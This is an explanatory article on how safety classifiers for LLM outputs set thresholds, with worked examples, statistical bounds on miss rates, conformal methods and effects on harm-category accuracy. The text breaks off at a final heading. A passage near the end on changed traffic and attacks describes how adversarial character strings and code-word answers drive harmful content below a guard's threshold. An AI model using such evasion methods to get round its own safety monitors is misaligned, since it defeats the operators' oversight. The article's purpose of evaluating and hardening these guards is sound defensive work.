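# Zero missed harms versus category accuracy in safety classifiers for LLM outputs

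## How output safety classifiers label responses and how their errors are counted

An output safety classifier, also called an output guard, is a model that reads an answer from a large language model (LLM), usually together with the user's prompt, and labels the response safe or harmful. Many of these classifiers also name the kind of harm, such as weapons, self-harm or hate. Companies place them between a chatbot and its users so the product can block a harmful answer or send it to a person for review.

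A safety classifier usually scores each response by how likely it is to be harmful and flags every response that scores at or above a threshold. An operator who cannot accept a single missed harm can lower the threshold until the classifier catches every harmful response in a test set. The classifier will then also flag more safe responses, and the harm categories it assigns can become less reliable.

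### Where the classifier sits

Many LLM products have two guards. An input guard screens the prompt to determine whether it should go to the model, and an output guard screens the model's response. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure service runs both the prompt and the completion (the model's answer) through a set of classification models.

The second guard labels the response itself because the prompt does not determine what the answer will contain. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, with an answer that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Screening the prompt could not catch that. A harmful prompt can also get a safe response, as when a request for arson techniques is met with a refusal or an account of how investigators trace a fire.

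Training a classifier to judge the response rather than the prompt is difficult. Lenin and colleagues built pairs in which the same prompt had one safe answer and one harmful one. A classifier trained on ordinary data labeled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it had learned to judge the prompt. This was easy to learn because only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its training data contained any safe text before the harm began. The team corrected the classifier with a second round of training on 106,043 responses, built around its mistakes. Good results on prompts are therefore weak evidence that a classifier can label responses correctly. Good results on a response test are also weak evidence if every dangerous question in the test gets a dangerous answer.

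OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. To address this, the classifier in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) detects refusals as a separate task and changes the verdict on the response to safe when it finds one. That seems risky for an answer that declines in its first sentence and then gives the procedure anyway, which Lenin and colleagues label unsafe.

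### How a classifier arrives at its label

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many later guards follow. The classifier is an LLM whose prompt contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a new line by the codes of the violated categories.

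The same model can also supply a harm probability. An LLM gives every possible token (a word or a piece of one) a probability before choosing one, so the probability of "unsafe" in the first position serves as a score between 0 and 1. Some software does not return this score. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* documents a wrapper for Llama Guard 3 that returns only the verdict and any category codes, from S1 to S14, so an operator who uses it cannot lower the threshold for flagging a response.

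Other classifiers give a separate score for each category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only violence is flagged. DuoGuard, a small multilingual classifier, works similarly. According to Mozilla.ai's page *DuoGuard*, it produces twelve independent probabilities, flags each one above 0.5, and uses the highest as the overall risk. DuoGuard reads a single text without a separate prompt, which makes an answer like "Sure, here is the recipe" harder to judge.

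Inan and colleagues also took the maximum score across categories when they compared Llama Guard with commercial services, and they did not check whether the highest-scoring category was the right one. Under this rule, a classifier that scores a drug recipe at 0.9 for hate and 0.1 for drugs gets full credit.

The last design scores the response while the model is still writing it. Chat products show an answer word by word, so a classifier that waits for the end may flag a harmful answer after the user has seen it. OpenAI's moderation scores, for example, arrive only after the full output. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard with two output layers for responses, one for risk and one for category, which run on every token. The guard flags a response once it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or "controversial", and it gives the whole response the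 second token's category, which is based only on the text generated by then. The category layer was trained only on unsafe and controversial examples, so when the guard flags a safe response by mistake, the layer still assigns a category to a kind of response it was not trained on.

Streaming guards differ in how they turn a run of scores into a decision:

- Lenin and colleagues stop the response when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The first condition lets a very short harmful answer trigger the guard.
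- *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each harm category, and different ones for prompts and responses.
- *SentGuard* (2026) scores whole sentences, on the argument that single tokens carry too little meaning and produce unstable decisions and frequent false alarms.

Streaming adds two more kinds of error. The guard can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one after the user has read the harmful part. The usual benchmarks miss the second kind because they record only whether the guard fired at some point. The Qwen Team measured timing separately, on 813 responses in which people had marked the first sentence to turn unsafe or controversial. The guard first flagged the response within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases.

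### Kinds of label

A binary label has two values, safe and harmful. A multi-class label takes exactly one value from a longer list, and a multi-label scheme allows several at once. To pick a single label, Zaratiana and colleagues use a softmax function, which turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the highest. Raising one label's score therefore lowers the other labels' probabilities. To allow several labels, they use a sigmoid function, which turns each raw score into its own probability, and the classifier applies every label at 0.5 or above. If none reaches 0.5, it returns the label with the highest probability.

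The list of categories is the taxonomy. The original one for Llama Guard is short:

- Violence & Hate
- Sexual Content
- Guns & Illegal Weapons
- Regulated or Controlled Substances
- Suicide & Self Harm
- Criminal Planning

Criminal Planning applies only when the text fits none of the other five categories. The output format allows several codes, but the training responses seem to have one label each, since the counts for the six categories and for safe responses add up to exactly the 13,997 responses in the data. Taxonomies can also differ between prompts and responses. For example, Qwen3Guard's "Jailbreak" category, which covers attempts to override a model's instructions, applies only to prompts.

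Severity labels are ordered, so an operator can choose the threshold at which text counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard grades text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator can count the middle grade as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on whose policy the test follows. The 4-billion-parameter version did better in strict mode on responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, but in loose mode on prompts from ToxicChat.

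A classifier can assign several labels to one text and also rate the severity of each. Azure AI Content Safety can label a text as both sexual and violent, and it rates each category from 0 to 7. A related product grades four categories of harm as safe, low, medium or high, with a threshold for each category. This setting is easy to misread because Microsoft calls the "low" threshold the least restrictive, although it flags everything of low severity and above and is therefore the strictest of the three.

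### Counting the errors

In an invented example of twelve responses, five are harmful and seven are safe. Each harmful response has a category from the Llama Guard taxonomy. The prevalence, which is the share of responses that are harmful, is 5 in 12.

| Response | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for assembling a pipe bomb | Harmful: weapons | 0.96 |
| A violent threat against a named neighbour | Harmful: violence and hate | 0.88 |
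| A script for stealing a bank login | Harmful: criminal planning | 0.71 |
| A history of gas attacks in the First World War | Safe | 0.64 |
| Tips for hiding self-injury from a doctor | Harmful: self-harm | 0.43 |
| Overdose limits for a common painkiller, written for nurses | Safe | 0.38 |
| A summary of a murder trial | Safe | 0.31 |
| A refusal that names the drug the user asked about | Safe | 0.27 |
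| A cheerful party plan that explains where to buy illegal drugs | Harmful: controlled substances | 0.24 |
| How to kill a frozen process on a computer | Safe | 0.12 |
| A lentil soup recipe | Safe | 0.06 |
| A table of French verbs | Safe | 0.02 |

With the threshold at 0.50 the classifier flags the first four. A confusion matrix sorts all twelve by what they are and what the classifier did with them:

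| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 3 true positives (TP) | 2 misses, or false negatives (FN) |
| **Safe** | 1 false alarm, or false positive (FP) | 6 true negatives (TN) |

Every common measure is a ratio of these four counts. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses, here 2 in 5. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The false alarm rate is the share of safe responses that the classifier flags. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

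With the threshold lowered to 0.20, the classifier catches the self-injury tips and the party plan, but it also flags the nurses' overdose limits, the murder trial and the refusal.

| Measure | Formula | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/7 = 0.14 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
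| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 6/9 = 0.67 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

The product now blocks every harmful response, but it also blocks four of its seven safe answers. Accuracy fell while F1 rose, which shows that F1 alone can hide how many safe answers a threshold blocks. The classifier's scores are the same in both columns. Only the operating point changed, which is the pair of miss rate and false alarm rate that a threshold produces.

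An ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. As the threshold falls, both rates rise or stay level. The area under the curve is the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random safe one. Here that happens in 30 of 35 pairs, so the area is 0.86. Google's *Classification* course recommends using the area to compare two models when the data are roughly balanced. Course material from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, calls the threshold "a choice", and Google's course bases that choice on the needs of the application.

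A classifier with several harm categories has a recall, a precision and an F1 for each, and these can be combined in two ways. PerMetrics' *Classification Metrics*, the manual of a software library, defines the macro average as the mean over classes, which weights each class equally, and the micro average as one calculation on the pooled counts. The choice matters when categories differ in size. Of the 7,447 harmful responses in the Llama Guard data, 4,292 were criminal planning and 96 were self-harm, so a classifier could misclassify nearly all the self-harm responses with little effect on its micro average.

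The confusion matrix above doesn't record whether the classifier chose the right category. At the lower threshold, it counts the party plan as a success whether the classifier files it under controlled substances or sexual content. One threshold determines whether the product blocks the response, so the category makes no difference to the user, who never sees the answer. But OpenAI suggests using categories for routing, audit trails and human-review queues, and a wrong category can send a self-harm case to the team that handles fraud.

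## Setting a threshold that misses no known harm, and what "zero" proves

To find a threshold with no misses, an operator needs a set of responses that people have already labeled as harmful or safe. The operator runs the classifier on the harmful responses and uses the lowest score as the threshold, because any higher threshold would miss the response with that score. The operator then runs the classifier on the safe responses and counts how many score at or above the threshold, which gives the number of false alarms that result from allowing no misses.

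In the twelve-response example above, the lowest-scoring harmful response is the party plan with the drug advice, so the zero-miss threshold is its score of 0.24, which produces four false alarms. Without the party plan, the threshold would be 0.43, and the only false alarm would be the history of gas attacks. The pipe bomb directions don't affect the threshold, which would be the same if they had scored 0.30. Because the threshold is a minimum, one unusual response can determine it entirely, while the same response would change an average only a little.

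A wrong label can do more damage. If an annotator had mistakenly marked the table of French verbs as harmful, the threshold would drop to 0.02 and the classifier would flag all twelve responses. Larger test sets don't fix this, because every added item is another chance for a mistake. Before the operator adopts the threshold, someone should reread the lowest-scoring items labeled harmful, preferably without seeing the scores, because a reviewer who throws out items for scoring low will also throw out the classifier's real misses.

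A software fault can also produce an outlying score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that reasoning models scoring prompts sometimes used up their whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software then recorded a default score. With an allowance of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. If the default is low, one empty answer to a harmful item is enough to set the threshold.

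Some scores are also too coarse for fine adjustment of the threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked commercial LLMs to score emails and got only 10 or 11 distinct values. No threshold can separate items with the same score, so lowering it by one value can add many false alarms at once.

### Three classifiers at two thresholds

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of a zero-miss threshold. It trained three binary classifiers on the AEGIS 2.0 safety dataset. Two used small, older language models, BERT and GPT-2, and the third used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 benign items from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups that Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated with GPT-3. The paper's printed harmful examples pair a prompt with a model's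 reply, so the test is closer to output screening than a test on prompts alone, though the replies don't read like a chatbot's answers.

They set two thresholds for each classifier, a balanced one that maximizes Youden's J (recall minus the false alarm rate) and a zero-miss one that they call "pessimistic". The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier and threshold | Misses in 100 | False alarms in 100 | Accuracy | F1 |
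|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced (0.48) | 14 | 6 | 0.900 | 0.90 |
| BERT, zero-miss (0.13) | 0 | 59 | 0.705 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, balanced (0.37) | 15 | 25 | 0.800 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, zero-miss (0.15) | 0 | 83 | 0.585 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 0 | 3 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

BERT caught 14 more harmful items but raised 53 more false alarms, almost four for each extra item caught. GPT-2 did slightly worse, with 58 more false alarms for 15 more harmful items. Flagging all 200 items would give an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, so GPT-2 at its zero-miss threshold is not much better than flagging everything.

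The difference between the models comes from how far apart they place the two classes. The area under the ROC curve was 0.823 for GPT-2, 0.956 for BERT and 0.994 for Llama. Llama scored every harmful item at 0.80 or higher and all but three benign items lower, so the balanced threshold was already a zero-miss threshold. BERT also had a high area, but its zero-miss threshold would flag 59 benign items. The area averages over all pairs of harmful and benign items, while the zero-miss threshold depends only on the lowest-scoring harmful item, which BERT scored at 0.13.

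Llama's result looks like a zero at no cost. But Kezins and colleagues also scored 10,000 harmful ToxiGen items that they had gathered for another part of the study, and the lowest scores were far below the thresholds:

| Classifier | Zero-miss threshold from 100 items | Lowest score among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 |

An operator would have to lower Llama's threshold from 0.80 to 0.003 to miss none of the 10,000 items. The paper gives no false alarm rate at 0.003, so its finding of zero misses without extra false alarms applies only to 100 particular items.

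Some of the low scores probably come from wrong labels. In one exchange labeled harmful that the classifiers missed, the prompt is a list of insults about women and the reply is a harmless remark about news articles from the Philadelphia area. An output classifier should call that reply safe. ToxiGen labels each statement by the prompt that produced it. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) re-annotated part of the data and called the labels "particularly noisy". When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people check a subset, the annotators judged 94.5% of the examples labeled toxic to be hate speech. If the other 5.5% are labeling errors and the rate is typical, a random sample of 100 harmful items has only about a 0.3% chance of containing no error.

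ToxiGen also contains some statements designed to be hard to classify. For about 14,000 of them, Hartvigsen and colleagues steered GPT-3 with a toxicity classifier so that toxic prompts produced text the classifier scored as benign. Some of that text is subtle hate and some is no longer hateful, but a zero-miss threshold treats both the same way.

Kezins and colleagues mainly wanted a formal guarantee. For each classifier, they drew a box around the harmful items' internal vectors, which the classifier computes just before its final score, and calculated the lowest score possible anywhere in the box. Every box contained points that scored below the threshold, so none could be certified. The single box around all the items was certain to fail because some of those items scored below the threshold.

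A second method fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same vectors and estimated what share of harmful items would score above the threshold if they followed those distributions. For BERT at the zero-miss threshold, the estimate was 100%, although at least one real harmful item scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. The 100% describes the fitted distributions, which did not account for an item the researchers already had.

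### What zero misses in n items shows

Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem, because a surgeon with no complications in 40 operations also wants to know what the zero is worth. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the answer from the probability of seeing no events. Suppose a classifier misses a share p of all harmful responses. If the n test items are independent draws from those responses, the probability of no miss among them is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean test very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

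(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. With 100 harmful items and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 harmful items with no misses, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

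This derivation assumes a threshold fixed before the test. The zero-miss procedure instead sets the threshold from the test items, so recall on them is always 100%. The same bound still holds. Let s be the score below which a share p of all harmful responses fall. The zero-miss threshold lets through more than p only if it is above s, and since it is the lowest of the n scores, all n must then be above s. Each item is above s with probability 1 − p, so all n are above it with probability (1 − p)^n. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, prove this as the extreme case of a more general result. The result needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the classifier's training must not have used the n items.

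If nothing distinguishes a new harmful response from the n old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The classifier misses it only if its score is the lowest, so the average miss rate is 1/(n + 1).

| Harmful items, none missed | Average miss rate of a zero-miss threshold | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
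| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

The low scores in the larger ToxiGen sample seem unsurprising. If the 100 test items were drawn at random from the 10,000, we would expect about 98 misses (9,900/101) among the other 9,900. Kezins and colleagues say only that "several" harmful items scored well below the thresholds.

All of this holds even for a classifier that can't tell harmful responses from safe ones. If a program gave every response a random number between 0 and 1, its zero-miss threshold from 100 harmful items would be around 0.01. It would catch about 99% of future harms, as the table shows, but it would also flag about 99% of safe responses. Missing none of the items that set the threshold is therefore no evidence of quality, but the false alarm rate at that threshold does indicate quality, provided the safe items resemble the product's ordinary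 traffic.

The bound also requires independent items, but test sets often contain near-copies. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated ToxiGen's toxic half from 13 sets of prompts, one per minority group, with each set drawing on 20 to 50 example sentences. A hundred items from such a source carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the true bound is looser than 3%.

### A separate bound for each category

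The bound applies to the mix of harmful responses in the test set. If a classifier missed none in a test set with the size and make-up of the Llama Guard data, which has only 96 self-harm responses, the upper bound would be 0.04% for harm in general and 3.1% for self-harm. A category with no test items has no bound. Kezins and colleagues make the same point about their certificates, which cover toxicity and exclude self-harm, privacy violations and weapons of mass destruction.

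A 1% bound in every category requires 299 harmful items per category, or 4,186 for the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3.

Even then, if the operator sets a zero-miss threshold for each category, each true miss rate has a 5% chance of being above 1%. With 14 independent categories, the chance that at least one is above 1% is 51%. To be 95% sure of all 14 together, the operator can divide the 5% among them, which raises the requirement to 561 items per category, or 7,854 in total. Rare harms need as many items as common ones, although examples of rare harms are the hardest to collect.

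Guaranteeing only an average miss rate takes fewer items. An average of 1% requires 99 items per category, or 1,386 for 14 categories. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single threshold can then cover every category. The operator calculates a threshold for each category and uses the most cautious one, which for a safety classifier is the lowest.

### Methods that promise a small miss rate

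An operator who can live with a small, known miss rate doesn't have to let the worst item decide. Conformal risk control keeps the average miss rate below a limit that the operator chooses. For a safety classifier it works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable average miss rate, α.
2. Score n harmful responses that nobody used to train the classifier. These are the calibration items.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the calibration items below it, k, and calculate (k + 1)/(n + 1).
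4. Use the highest threshold at which the result is no greater than α. If there is none, flag everything.

With 100 items and a limit of 5%, the method allows four misses, since 5/101 is just under 0.05. The threshold is then the fifth-lowest harmful score. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next response as a miss. The proof is again the ranking argument that the classifier misses a new response only if it ranks among the lowest k + 1 of n + 1 scores. With a limit of 1%, the method allows no misses on the same 100 items and returns the zero-miss threshold. With a limit of 0.5%, no threshold qualifies and the classifier has to flag every response.

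The full method covers any error that never grows as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the guarantee can fail badly. Missed harms meet the condition, because lowering the threshold never creates a new miss. The share of responses given the wrong category may not meet it, so the method can't simply be applied to category accuracy.

The calibration items must also all be harmful. If the operator mixed in safe responses, the limit would apply to misses as a share of all traffic. If 2% of traffic were harmful, a classifier could miss half of the harm and still meet a 1% limit. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which screens orders for synthetic DNA, calibrates only on hazardous sequences to get this kind of guarantee.

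Conformal risk control limits an average over many possible calibration sets, but each operator has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with the share of missed polyp pixels limited to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, that share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, more than 40% of the splits exceeded the limit.

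Neyman-Pearson classification gives a stronger guarantee that the true miss rate is below α with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The procedure of Tong and colleagues also sorts the calibration items' scores and picks one by rank, but it picks a more cautious rank. At 95% confidence, it allows k misses among n calibration items, where k is the largest number for which a binomial variable with n trials and probability α has at most a 5% chance of being k or lower. With 100 items and α = 5%, it allows one miss. With fewer than 59 items, no rank is cautious enough for that α.

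The same binomial calculation shows what each rule delivers with 100 harmful items, if no two scores are equal:

| Rule | Misses allowed in 100 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-miss threshold | 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 5% limit | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Conformal risk control, 5% limit | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Five misses, no correction | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |

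Most people would do what the last row describes and raise the threshold until the test set shows 5% misses. Tong and colleagues simulated this kind of rule on 1,000 datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers kept the true error under the limit. Cross-validation, which repeats the measurement on different parts of the data, did no better.

Allowing even one miss makes the threshold much less sensitive to a single strange item, because adding or removing one item moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranking. Wrong labels still affect the threshold. According to *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), label noise makes the ordinary Neyman-Pearson procedure too conservative, so a safety classifier would raise more false alarms than the limit on misses requires. The paper corrects this by using a less extreme rank.

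Researchers have applied these ideas to other alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of camera-based fire alarms, while Bista and colleagues use the method to limit false alarms on email instead. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. How to weigh false alarms against misses is a separate decision.

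### Changed traffic and deliberate attacks

All of these bounds assume that future harmful responses are exchangeable with the calibration items, meaning that any ordering of the old and new items is equally likely. Adding a language, a tool or a new kind of customer to a product can quickly break that assumption.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows how much a classifier's miss rate can vary between test sets. Llama Guard 3, using its ordinary safe-or-unsafe verdict, missed 15% of a curated set of violations. It missed 46% of the attacks on AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent as it uses tools. The higher miss rate is not very surprising, because these attacks are not the harmful chat content that Llama Guard's categories describe. The false alarm rate barely changed, at 9% and 10%, so an operator who checked only false alarms would not have noticed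 the increase in misses.

Leong tested calibrated guarantees on prompts with four binary safety classifiers, aiming to include the correct label for 90% of prompts. Llama Guard included it for 89% before the prompts changed, but for only 17.5% of paraphrased harmful prompts. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so new wording explains only part of the fall. An operator who calibrates on everyday traffic, in which harm is rare, faces a similar problem when an attack begins. A zero-miss threshold avoids this particular mistake because it is set using harmful items.

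Corrections for changed traffic exist, but they need information that an operator seldom has. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if each calibration item is weighted by how much more or less common its kind has become. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the theory to thresholds that change as calibration data accumulate, but it also takes the weights as given. When Leong estimated the weights from the data, Llama Guard recovered only 1.5 percentage points on the paraphrased prompts. The estimator separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the same minimal weight. On another test, with newer jailbreak prompts, compressing the data to 32 dimensions first raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%.

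If the weights are unknown, the miss rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new harms, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. *CRC-Screen* estimates this distance by comparing histograms of scores, and describes the estimate as coarse. To make the same estimate for an output classifier, the operator would have to collect and label a fresh sample of harmful responses, which could be used directly to set a new threshold.

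Monitoring the scores themselves is a precaution that takes fewer resources. Leong compared the most recent scores with a stored reference sample, and the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. In mixed traffic, though, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until the monitor was recalibrated on representative data.

The bound assumes that harmful responses arrive by chance, but an attacker looks for ones that score below the threshold. Even with blind guessing, if the miss rate is 1% and each attempt is an independent draw, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response through, and the attacker can then reuse whatever worked. An attacker who can run the classifier privately does much better. Leong took harmful prompts that one classifier had scored at 0.95 or higher and used an automated search to add a string of characters to each. Of the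 22 that were checked, 20 then scored 0.01 or lower. For comparison, BERT's zero-miss threshold in the ToxiGen test was 0.13.

Attacking an output classifier is less direct, because the attacker has to get the chatbot to write the evasive text, for example by asking for the answer in code words. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a guarantee against attacks. The operator lists the changes an attacker might make, scores every calibration item under the worst of them, and sets the threshold from those scores. The guarantee holds only for changes on the list, and nobody can list every way of rewording a paragraph.

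## What a lower threshold does to the accuracy of harm categories

Lowering the threshold affects the harm categories as well as the number of flags, and whether the categories seem to get better or worse depends on which responses one counts. An invented test set has 900 safe and 100 harmful responses. At its ordinary threshold, the classifier flags 18 safe responses and catches 90 harmful ones, 81 of them with the right category. At a threshold low enough to miss nothing, it flags 270 safe responses and catches all 100 harmful ones, 85 of them with the right category.

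| Measure | Ordinary threshold | Zero-miss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy (every label right, over all responses) | (882 + 81) / 1,000 = 96.3% | (630 + 85) / 1,000 = 71.5% |
| Category accuracy over all harmful responses | 81 / 100 = 81% | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| Category accuracy over caught harmful responses | 81 / 90 = 90% | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| Share of flags with the right category | 81 / 108 = 75% | 85 / 370 = 23% |

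With the same classifier and the same responses, one measure rises by 4 points and another falls by 52 because they have different denominators.

Category accuracy over all harmful responses counts a miss as a wrong category. Its denominator stays at 100, so each newly caught response either raises the accuracy or leaves it unchanged. Accuracy can fall only if the lower threshold also changes the labels of responses the classifier had already caught.

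Category accuracy is measured over caught responses, which increase from 90 to 100 at the lower threshold. If the 81 correct labels stay the same, the classifier labeled only four of the ten newly caught responses correctly, which lowers category accuracy from 90% to 85%.

False alarms also lower category accuracy when it is measured as the share of all flags with the right category. A safe response has no correct harm category, so any category the classifier assigns to it is wrong.

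Exact-match accuracy falls by 24.8 points because the classifier gets 252 more safe responses wrong and only four more harmful ones right. The drop therefore provides almost no evidence about how well the classifier distinguishes weapons from drugs.

Four out of ten is an invented figure, but it seems plausible that newly caught responses would have worse labels. A harmful response with a low score usually has few obvious signs of harm, and those signs also help a classifier name the category. *SafeLens* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes a guard that sorts videos into "safe" and six kinds of harm. A fast model keeps the videos it is confident about and passes the rest to a slower model. The fast model was more accurate on the videos it kept when the confidence threshold was higher. This is only suggestive, because confidence in a label is different from a harm score.

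The share of flags with the right category also depends on how common harmful responses are. If only 1% of the responses were harmful and the classifier made errors at the same rates, that share would be 28% at the ordinary threshold and under 3% at the zero-miss threshold. Both measures of category accuracy over harmful responses would stay the same. A developer could therefore truthfully report 85% category accuracy over harmful responses while reviewers find the right category on about one flag in 36.

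### One label for each response

How the wrong labels arise depends on the classifier's design. In the twelve-response example, the summary of a murder trial scored 0.31. In a single-label classifier, that score might be the sum of 0.20 for violence and hate, 0.07 for criminal planning and 0.04 for all other harms, with the remaining 0.69 for safe. The summary passes at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.20 the classifier flags it and has to assign a harm category. It assigns "violence and hate", the most probable harm, although "safe" is more than three times as probable.

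The classifier puts flagged safe responses in whichever category shares their vocabulary. In the same example, it would probably put both the overdose limits for nurses and the refusal that names a drug in controlled substances. That category would then contain three flagged responses, of which only the party plan is harmful.

Even with a single threshold, the share of flagged outputs that are actually safe can vary by harm category. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to read reasoning traces, the working that some LLMs write out before they answer, and used one threshold for all of them. About 6% of the traces the classifier flagged on questions about economic harm were safe, compared with 19% for violence and 21% for sex, where fiction and other borderline material are more common.

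The way false alarms are distributed across categories affects any score that averages over them. Suppose the 100 harmful responses in the invented test set fall evenly into five categories, and the classifier gives each category 17 right labels and three wrong ones. If the 270 false alarms spread evenly, every category has an F1 of 0.36, and so does the macro F1 over harm categories. If all 270 land in one category, the total number of errors is the same, but that category has an F1 of 0.11, the other four have 0.85, and the macro F1 is 0.70.

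Some single-label classifiers also let the operator set a threshold for each category. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that chooses one label from "safe" and 28 harm categories. When the top label is a harm category, the guard flags the text only if that category's probability reaches its own threshold. In their tests, the developers set every threshold to 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

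This rule is more likely to miss harms that fit two categories. A phishing script might get 0.45 for economic crimes, 0.40 for property infringement and 0.15 for safe. The total probability of harm is 0.85, but the script passes at a threshold of 0.8 because the top category has only 0.45. A finer taxonomy makes such misses more likely because it splits the probability among more categories.

Under this rule, there may also be no threshold that catches every harmful response. If a harmful response gets 0.34 for "safe" and 0.22 for each of three harm categories, "safe" is the top label, and the response passes even with every category threshold at zero. To catch it, an operator has to add up the harm probabilities, which come to 0.66, and apply the threshold to the total.

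Another rule is to assign the most probable category that clears its own threshold. Under this rule, changing one category's threshold can change labels that were already right. A response that scores 0.45 for drugs and 0.35 for self-harm gets the drugs label if both thresholds are 0.3. If the operator later raises the drugs threshold to 0.5 to reduce false alarms, the same response gets the self-harm label, even though its scores haven't changed.

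### A threshold for each category

In a multi-label classifier, lower thresholds rarely remove a right label, but they add wrong ones.

Wrong labels become more common as the number of categories grows. OpenAI's moderation model has 13 categories. If each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly labeling a safe response, 88% of safe responses would get no label. At 10% per category, only 25% would. Actual errors are correlated, since a violent text is likely to trigger the labels for violence, graphic violence and threats together. More safe responses would therefore get no label than if errors were independent, and the rest would get several each.

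Harmful responses also get surplus labels. If one category is right for a response and each of the other twelve has a 10% chance of being wrongly added, only 28% of such responses would get exactly the right set of labels, even if the classifier never missed the right one. Exact-match accuracy counts a response with one surplus label as a complete failure. That is harsh if a person reads all the labels, but reasonable if each label opens a separate case.

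"Zero misses" in this design can also mean either that every harmful response gets some label or that every harmful response gets the right one. Suppose a response with tips for hiding self-injury scores 0.9 for violence and 0.1 for self-harm. If the operator only needs some label, the violence label is enough and the self-harm threshold can stay where it is. If the operator needs the right label, the self-harm threshold has to drop to 0.1, and every other response that scores at least 0.1 for self-harm gets that label too.

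A product that only blocks responses can use the looser meaning, but one that sends self-harm cases to trained staff needs the stricter one. Under the stricter meaning, the share of harmful responses whose labels include the right category is 100% by construction. A classifier that put all 13 labels on every response would also reach 100%, so the figure is uninformative without the number of labels per response.

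### A harm gate and a separate category layer

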